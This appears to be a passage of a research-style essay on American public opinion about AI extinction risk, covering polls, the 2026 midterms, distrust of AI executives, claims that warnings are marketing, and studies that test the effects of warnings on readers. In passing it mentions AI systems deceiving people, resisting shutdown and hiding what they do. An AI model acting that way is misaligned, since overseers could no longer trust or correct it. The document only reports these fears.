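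Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs prefer the explanation that a danger seems theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In their poll, most voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

Jain compares this with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022. The comparison works well for mass unemployment but badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to punish the politicians responsible. Voters would have to react to a smaller event first, and Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of incident that might have prompted a reaction, but AI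 still ranked far behind the cost of living in October.

People also seem to see AI as a greater danger to society than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% rated AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% said the same about the risk to themselves. That difference makes sense for a danger like job loss, which affects only some people, but extinction would affect everyone, so most of those who gave the high rating only for society were probably thinking about something else.

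The simplest explanation is that AI competes with other problems. Before the election, the country was at war and prices were rising. Subsidies that had lowered the cost of health insurance for 22 million people had expired, and the health research organization KFF estimated that subsidized customers would pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan, according to EconoTimes. A voter facing that increase might well put healthcare first, since her vote might change what she pays. If both candidates in her district say they support AI safety rules, the issue gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

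Some people may also feel that nothing they do will matter. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 64% of adults thought companies should never develop superhuman AI, or only after confirming that it's controllable and safe. Yet 67% expected it to be developed, and only 23% thought something would prevent it. About six in ten Americans told Pew Research Center in 2025 that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Wiblin argued that people who disliked smartphones could refuse to buy one, but a worker whom AI replaces can't opt out. All this is consistent with fatalism, though none of these questions tested whether people gave AI a low priority because they felt powerless.

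The last possibility is that many of the 27% don't really believe what they told the pollster. When Eom and colleagues presented the statement "I have heard people say that AI can 'hallucinate' or make things up", 23.5% neither agreed nor disagreed. That answer is hard to interpret, since a person either remembers hearing this or doesn't. Respondents who answer this way about their own memory may also give little thought to a question about the end of the world.

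In The Argument's poll, expecting extinction hardly affected people's priorities. This may be because respondents hadn't thought much about their answers. But sincere believers might also vote on issues such as rent if they think disaster is decades away or inevitable. Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking the same people again a month later. Sincere believers should mostly give the same answer, and pollsters could then ask them when they expect the disaster and whether they think voting would help.

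### AI in the 2026 midterms

Sanders and Schneier predicted in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026) that AI would become a key issue for voters, and complained that few political leaders were taking a strong stand on it. They were partly right, as the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. The candidates mostly talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so a voter could hear a lot about AI from them without hearing about superintelligence.

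Data centers were the most concrete part of the argument. In Gallup's poll, 30% called their construction extremely important to their vote, a large share for an industrial building, though well below the figure for Iran. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building an AI data center in their community and 21% supported it. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year. A data center is close and visible, and a county board can block it, so it doesn't seem distant or out of people's control the way superintelligence does.

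Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which fits the polls. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well. This is weaker evidence of what voters wanted than it appears, because in such a one-sided election a group could do well just by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

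Transformer wrote that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature. Politicians can act on an issue that few people vote on, particularly when large majorities of both parties tell pollsters they want rules, but they lose few votes if they don't.

### What people worry about instead

Anthropic (2026) published the largest survey of specific fears. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over on the company's behalf how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss was the most common fear, with 64% at least somewhat worried about it, followed by dependency, meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%).

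Americans mentioned three kinds of misuse (crime, surveillance and terrorism) more often than AI "going rogue". The company's text gives no percentage for going rogue, but only three harms worried a majority and every harm worried at least a quarter, so roughly 25% to 50% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about it. In a country of over 300 million people, that group includes many who have probably never heard of Anthropic.

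Anthropic notes that the most common fears about AI are near-term and concrete, and that each has a precedent. Machines have replaced workers before, and social media had already spread plenty of misinformation. No earlier technology resisted being switched off, so most people have nothing in their own lives to compare with loss of control.

Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Only about a fifth of people who feared becoming dependent on AI said that losing access to it tomorrow would seriously disrupt them, compared with about a third of those who didn't have this fear. People can therefore worry about AI problems they haven't experienced, so the remoteness of loss of control seems to be only a partial explanation for its low ranking.

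After the Coxon resignation, more people in Quinnipiac's poll still worried about misuse of AI than about autonomous AI agents, by 52% to 33%. That September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, CBS News summed up its own poll by saying that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs, a worry that predated the headlines.

One study appears to contradict all this. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 American adults with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. It found that the public feared AI getting out of control, while the influential figures emphasized regulation. The sample is much smaller than Anthropic's, and the researchers collected opinions through an interactive website rather than an ordinary questionnaire. But the main reason its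 result differs may be the word "control". Yam told Wiblin about a teacher who feared that AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity and creativity. The teacher might well say that AI is getting out of control without meaning a superintelligence that copies itself to another server.

### The public and the experts

Pew surveyed more than 5,000 adults and about 1,000 AI experts and found that the experts were much more optimistic than the public on most subjects. Surveys don't support the idea that the public is less worried than the experts and will catch up once it hears about the danger. Yam discussed the Pew results with Wiblin.

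| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about AI causing job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Would trust AI with important decisions | 13% | 51% |

Yet many researchers also give extinction a probability that would alarm most people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey was conducted in 2023, so it doesn't reflect what researchers have learned since.

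The two surveys are compatible, because one person can hold both views. In the study by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Many members of the public, by contrast, expect AI to go badly in ordinary ways, through lost jobs and children not learning to write essays.

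So it isn't clear that the public is less worried about extinction than researchers are. Someone who puts the risk at 10% doesn't think extinction is likely, so most researchers in the survey could easily have fallen outside The Argument's 27%. Voters may be more pessimistic on that question, though their answers are probably less considered.

"Experts" also covers people with very different opinions. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios. But in the Bryson Gillette poll, 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group. Safety researchers like Hubinger are a small part of the field but give a large share of the warnings.

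The same poll suggests that people who know more about AI are more worried, at least when a test measures their knowledge. Among adults who scored high on questions about AI's current abilities, 79% considered potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. People who merely described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were closer to the low scorers. Part of this pattern comes from the test itself, which gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, so anyone who had followed the warnings was likely to score higher. It is also unclear whether informing people makes them more worried or whether worried people inform themselves.

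Experts overestimate how often the public interacts with AI. Nearly 80% of the experts Pew surveyed thought Americans do so almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they do. An executive who makes the same mistake on television could easily assume that viewers know what an AI agent is and why it might resist being switched off.

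## Whether the public trusts the people giving the warnings

Viewers who understand a warning about AI still have to decide whether to believe the person giving it, who often runs an AI company. Company leaders know more than almost anyone about systems they haven't released, but they profit from selling them. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found serious flaws in common software, most people had no way to check the claim. An independent expert would have had less reason to exaggerate, but usually wouldn't have seen the model.

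### Distrusting the speaker and believing the warning

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. In Anthropic's own survey, from late 2025, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI, the lowest figure for any institution it listed.

Governments didn't do much better, with 20% each for the federal government and international bodies and 19% for state and local governments. Only independent experts stood out, with 43%. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, respondents trusted neither political party to handle the problems AI will create, according to The Washington Times (2026). When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the tech industry itself came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments (26%)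 and Congress (24%). General distrust may explain this odd result, since voters who distrusted every option still had to pick one unless they wanted no regulation at all.

Many people probably distrust the leaders of AI companies without having a particular leader in mind. In a January 2026 poll of about 1,800 people for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, 26% had a favorable one and 30% an unfavorable one. Yet only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion of "the leaders of AI companies". Altman may have become better known by September, and some respondents may have been thinking of Mark Zuckerberg, whose company also builds AI. In the January poll, 49% viewed Zuckerberg unfavorably and only 18% had no opinion of him.

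Despite this low trust, most people don't dismiss the leaders' warnings. In Politico's September poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, which The Express Tribune describes as meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important. Landymore describes the same answer more harshly, as "a marketing stunt". About a quarter of respondents gave neither answer, and neither account mentions an option for people who thought the leaders both believed their warnings and were using them as marketing.

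Even if everyone who called the warnings marketing also distrusted the leaders, almost half the country would still distrust the leaders without calling their warnings marketing. This estimate is approximate because the figures come from two polls with different samples, but the group is too large to be the result of polling error.

People can reasonably believe a warning from someone they distrust. If a factory owner tells the town that one of his chemical tanks might explode, neighbors who have never trusted him could still believe this, because owners rarely say such things about their own tanks. They would then trust him even less to run the factory. Some Americans may likewise distrust AI leaders because they believe what the leaders say about the danger.

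The trust questions also cover more than honesty. Anthropic asked who should make decisions, and a person can think Amodei is telling the truth about his fears without wanting him to decide what happens next. Some people also believe in the danger without relying on the leaders. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only about half thought the leaders meant what they said, so at least roughly one in eight respondents saw the risk without saying they thought the leaders were sincere.

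### The case that warnings are marketing

The neighbors' reasoning works only if the warning is bad for the factory. Some critics think that warnings of extinction are good for AI companies, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A technology that could wipe out humanity must be extremely powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for a more powerful technology.
3. Frightened governments write rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.
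4. Leaders who warn of extinction therefore help their own companies, and that is why they do it.

People can benefit from a warning they would have given anyway, so the benefit doesn't show why they gave it. The more careful critics don't base their criticism on motive. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and jokes that an AI capable of ending civilization can surely handle your work emails. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, borrows "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour doesn't doubt that the people warning of extinction believe what they say.

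The claim that AI companies issue warnings to make their products look powerful is more plausible for warnings about misuse than for warnings about loss of control. A company that says its model is too good at hacking is also saying that the model works. Sam Altman made this complaint about a competitor, accusing Anthropic of fear-based marketing for Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But a company that warns about loss of control is telling customers that its product may ignore instructions and hide what it is doing, which is a strong reason not to trust it with work such as answering email.

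Serazio's own research also gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. AI companies apparently don't use their paid airtime to warn that AI could end the world.

The warnings have not made AI popular either. In the NBC poll, 26% of voters had a favorable view of AI and 46% a negative one, and 57% thought its downsides outweighed its benefits. Nobody knows how much of this is due to the warnings, since people also dislike AI for taking jobs and using electricity. But Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported in March 2026 that several chief executives had privately told the outlet they were nervous about a backlash strong enough to power a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. Their worry is a reason to doubt that the warnings are a marketing campaign.

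**Attracting investors.** Investors may react differently from the public. Axios argues that describing AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, scares consumers but helps with fundraising, because it supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. The public's dislike also hurts Anthropic less than it would hurt a phone maker, because about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to CBS News. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Years of warnings clearly hadn't frightened investors away, though the company's fast-growing sales are enough to explain why they invested.

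Most heads of the largest technology firms play down the danger of extinction from AI, though they should be talking it up if doing so attracted money. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than any other company, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Some of these remarks predate ChatGPT, but Huang was still rejecting the warnings in September 2026. The main exception is Elon Musk, whom Zuckerberg tried to persuade to tone down his warnings in 2014. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies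 like Facebook would do the world harm.

Even if a start-up needs a dramatic story more than Microsoft and Amazon, which have plenty of other things to sell, that doesn't easily explain Altman's record. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and in a long blog post in September 2024 the only drawback he specified was upheaval in the job market. He softened his warnings while OpenAI's need for money was growing enormously. By September 2026 he was warning the United Nations about loss of control, but for at least a couple of years he seems to have either thought optimism was the better pitch or changed his mind about the danger.

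Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for safety tests whose cost would bankrupt a small competitor. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

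*Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reports that Amodei called for regulation in an ABC News interview in June 2026. The company's published framework includes mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models and government authority to block or recall dangerous ones. Since Anthropic builds some of those models, a regulator with this authority could take its main product off the market. That doesn't rule out self-interest, because a business can welcome a burden that weighs more on its rivals. A better test would be who bears the cost of complying. Rules that apply only to the few companies spending billions on training would do little to keep out small competitors, while rules that apply to all developers might.

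The industry as a whole doesn't seem to be following the strategy Sacks described. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, and the state's governor vetoed it in 2024.

Some critics on the left think the warnings distract from AI's existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich. The warnings don't seem to have had this effect. The press wrote far more about jobs and misinformation than about extinction, and voters in 2026 were still talking about data centers.

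### Sacks's complaint and Amodei's reply

Sacks has also complained that the warnings are bad for business, saying on the *All-In* podcast that AI chief executives are "scaring the bejeezus out of the public" (Axios, March 2026). After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Sacks told CBS, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days later he blamed public fear on advocacy campaigns and media coverage, and called it a "fear-mongering playbook". President Trump had just called the executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*). Sacks also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

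These complaints are hard to reconcile. If the executives are clumsily ruining their own industry's reputation, they aren't very good strategists. They could be trying to influence regulators and putting off the public by accident, but a rational strategist would presumably have stopped once AI was less popular in the NBC poll than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

Sacks also has interests of his own, as a venture capitalist and co-chair of the president's technology advisory board, which consists of industry executives and venture capitalists. Yann LeCun, another prominent skeptic, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If profit is a reason to discount what Amodei says, the same applies to Sacks and LeCun.

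*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his most useful contribution, a challenge to the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, than on a regulator that approves new models. Liability was also the most popular measure in Anthropic's survey, where 47% of respondents put it among their top three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity. However, it doesn't work for a disaster so severe that no lawsuit is possible afterward.

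Challenging AI companies to slow down is a fair but harsh test of their sincerity. A company that stopped on its own would lose a lot of money, and very few people would still call its warnings marketing. But refusing doesn't prove insincerity. If Amodei believes that a less careful rival would take the lead, he can be frightened and still keep building. Seymour thinks this belief is what makes the danger convenient, because the risk becomes the justification for building the technology. The reasoning may be sincere, but it would permit nearly anything as long as a worse competitor was in the race.

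Amodei responded to the charge of alarmism on *60 Minutes* by saying that his concerns are genuine and that his predictions will turn out right more often than wrong. He defended himself again in August 2026, in a long post on X about regulation and his company's habit of discussing AI's risks. Fortune (2026) reports that he was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticized him on *All-In*. His word alone can't settle whether he is sincere, because someone who was exaggerating would also deny it.

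### The opposite charge

Other critics think the leaders understate the risk. Coxon claimed that people building AI privately fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down for the press. Zvi Mowshowitz said much the same about Anthropic's prospectus. If they are right, viewers who discount Amodei's warnings because he has a product to sell are adjusting in the wrong direction.

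AI company leaders have reasons to soften their warnings, because they have to reassure employees, customers and investors. The executives who told Axios they were nervous about a backlash also said they were looking for a more uplifting message. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly in answer to his reputation as a doomer.

But there is little direct evidence of what the leaders say in private. Coxon could know what his colleagues feared without knowing what Altman or Hassabis thinks. The gap between private and public statements may also have narrowed at Anthropic. Right after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly backed him with his own estimate of the chance of extinction. Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned.

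A leader can also exaggerate to one audience and soften the message for another. For example, they could tell investors that the technology will transform everything and tell a breakfast show that there is no need to panic. The charges of exaggeration and softening can therefore both be true, and neither implies that the public version is about right.

### Evidence of sincerity

Early statements are some of the best evidence of whether a warning is sincere, because people made them before they had anything to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry at the time, and he founded Anthropic eight years later. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI,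 he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. In 2026 he called for a coordinated slowdown, which is a version of the same idea. This record makes it very unlikely that he invented his fears to sell Claude, though it doesn't show whether commercial pressure now affects how he words them.

Accounts of private meetings would be even better evidence of sincerity, and at least one exists. According to *The New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's policy adviser Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired, gave executives a presentation in 2017 on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI companies. Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. Some people in that meeting seem to have been worried about catastrophe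 while another was thinking about money, which is a good reason not to ask whether "AI leaders" in general are sincere.

Some people have risked or given up large sums to give a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Marketing doesn't explain this well unless somebody secretly compensated them, which Sacks would have to show to call a resignation orchestrated. The sacrifices are strong evidence that these employees meant what they said, but only weak evidence about the chief executives, who kept their shares.

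Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, and the figures don't compare academics with company staff, so the survey doesn't quite show that outside experts are just as worried. Still, so many people with no product to sell share the fear that the companies can't have invented it. Alexander is less convincing when he cites Hinton as an unaffiliated expert, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out, and so belongs with the people who left the companies.

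Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted by Axios, thinks the warnings are part fundraising and probably "a little part ego", among other things. Both can be right, because a founder who truly fears AI may notice that talking about the fear appeals to investors, and do it more often. A poll that makes people choose between belief and marketing can't measure this combination of motives, which is a reason to be careful with Politico's 26%.

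Even proof of sincerity wouldn't show that the warnings are correct. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they are saying but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. He points out that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer thinking that was worried about superintelligence long before ChatGPT. Amodei's 2013 discussion supports Alexander, because it shows that Amodei was worried before he had a company, but it also supports Karpf, because it shows that Amodei was already talking with members of that community. The survey of researchers is a partial answer to Karpf, since most academics who present at AI conferences aren't Rationalists.

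Viewers can't judge most of the evidence about AI risk for themselves, and the experts they trust most usually can't test a model before its release. Mandatory independent testing would let those experts check some of the claims AI companies make, especially claims about what a model can already do.

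## Experiments that show people warnings about AI

Warnings about existential risk usually make people somewhat more worried about AI, at least when they are surveyed immediately afterward. Researchers have found this with headlines, articles, videos and a live talk. They know much less about whether the worry lasts or leads anyone to act.

### The distraction objection

Critics of the warnings, such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, say talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics often add that the focus on extinction suits AI companies, which can talk about a future danger without changing today's products.

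The objection that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms depends on attention being scarce. If it is right, someone who reads about superintelligence may come to care less about, for example, the software that screens job applications. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether readers react this way.

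Three experiments between February and June 2024 included 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants saw no headlines, and the rest saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were about present harms, and a third's were about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

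The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
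| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

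The existential headlines raised ratings of existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, a real but modest effect. With or without the headlines, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

Only one result fits the distraction objection. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment. The drop didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, whose results are hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points out of ten. If such headlines do distract readers, the effect is probably small. The difference between the two experiments might be due to chance or to nationality, since half of the second experiment's participants were British and all of the third's were American.

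Hoes and Gilardi's title makes a stronger claim than their results section, where they say they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The other half of the finding also needs some care, because the clear increase was in what people thought AI could do. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and the researchers recognized that this wording combined two judgments. A reader could come away thinking that AI is capable of ending humanity without thinking that it will.

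The experiments also tested only the effects on individual readers' thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that they leave open whether talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding or the attention of regulators. This may be the more serious version of the objection, because a person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't spend the same money twice and a news programme can lead with only one story.

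Critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions part of this argument. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Existential risk also gets too little news coverage to push out much else. But articles are easier to count than grants or hearings, and a fair test would check whether funding and official attention for problems like bias fell below their earlier trend after the extinction statement of May 2023.

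### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that chatbots may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

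*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's views before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies go ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most people chose the same range both times.

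| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers changed their views the most, probably because the others had already heard the arguments and made up their minds. But the groups are tiny, with only nine people making up the newcomers' 60% and two making up the experts' 20%.

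The order of the questions may also have made this pattern look stronger than it was. The organizers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard before. People who had just listened to an hour of unfamiliar arguments might have been more likely to say they used to know only "a little" than people who heard nothing new. The people most surprised by the talk would then end up in the newcomer group.

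The study had no control group, so we don't know how people's answers would have changed without the talk. Some people choose a different range when they answer the same question twice because they aren't sure, but that can't explain much here, since 29 people moved up and only six moved down. Politeness or social pressure is harder to rule out, even in an anonymous poll, because everyone had just listened to Soares argue for an hour that AI will kill them. A comparison group who heard a skeptic would have shown whether Soares's arguments mattered or whether any hour spent thinking about AI raises people's estimates. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because the talk didn't convince them, the average change for the whole audience was smaller than for those who answered both.

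The audience had also chosen to come. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked about the same statement in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's median estimate of the risk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave for a similar question in 2023. People who would never attend such an event might have more room to change their minds, or they might dismiss the warning entirely, and this audience's responses don't show which is more likely.

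### Three minutes of reading

In an online pilot study, Noah Wilson found that after reading about catastrophic risks from AI for an average of three minutes, 79% of participants were more concerned about them and about 80% were more supportive of federal regulation. He concluded that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable", meaning easy to change.

The study doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One listed experts' worries, one explained why AI systems might pursue goals too literally, one compared superintelligence to an adult whom a child has to hire, and one told a story about people gradually losing control. He then asked how the text had affected their concern. Participants didn't rate their concern beforehand, so the 79% figure relies on their own accounts of how much it had changed. People who have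 just been paid to read something alarming can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Every participant read a warning, so there was no control group. And 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family, whom he thanks for listening to him talk about AI risks for months.

He also describes the effect on concern as moderate, based on Cohen's f. This statistic measures how much concern differed between readers of the four texts, not how much any text changed its readers' concern. The differences weren't statistically significant. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, so it is worth testing again on more people.

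*Paper Summary*, a post about an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, reports a better measure. In ten surveys of 50 people each, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they saw a news item or video. By another measure in the study, 40% of participants became more aware of the danger, about half of Wilson's 79%. The materials were different, but some of that gap probably arose because Wilson asked people to judge their own change.

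*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is the most careful and least dramatic of the reading studies. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles. They tested everyone on the text and dropped three people who got too many answers wrong. After reading, the remaining 97 viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

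But Hou and colleagues couldn't tell whether the packet changed views on losing control of AI, and it had little or no effect on views about AI replacing workers. Participants answered different questions about losing control before and after reading, which makes a change harder to detect, and the sample was small (97 people). Still, the results suggest that a frightening text can make people feel worse about AI in general without convincing them of its particular argument.

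In the study's main experiment, another 718 people read neutral texts that either did or didn't describe AI in human terms, such as "think" and "make decisions". The wording made little difference. Over a single reading, a text's content seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person, though critics often complain that such language misleads the public.

### Extinction messages or concrete ones

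These changes in opinion don't necessarily lead people to sign a petition or call a senator. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about jobs and children mobilize people, while messages about extinction don't. They think the risk of extinction is real, but their argument is about how to get people to demand rules for AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself sounds unrealistic to them. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. As evidence that the public isn't interested, Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI suicide"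 rose far higher in August 2025, when the news covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Those about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

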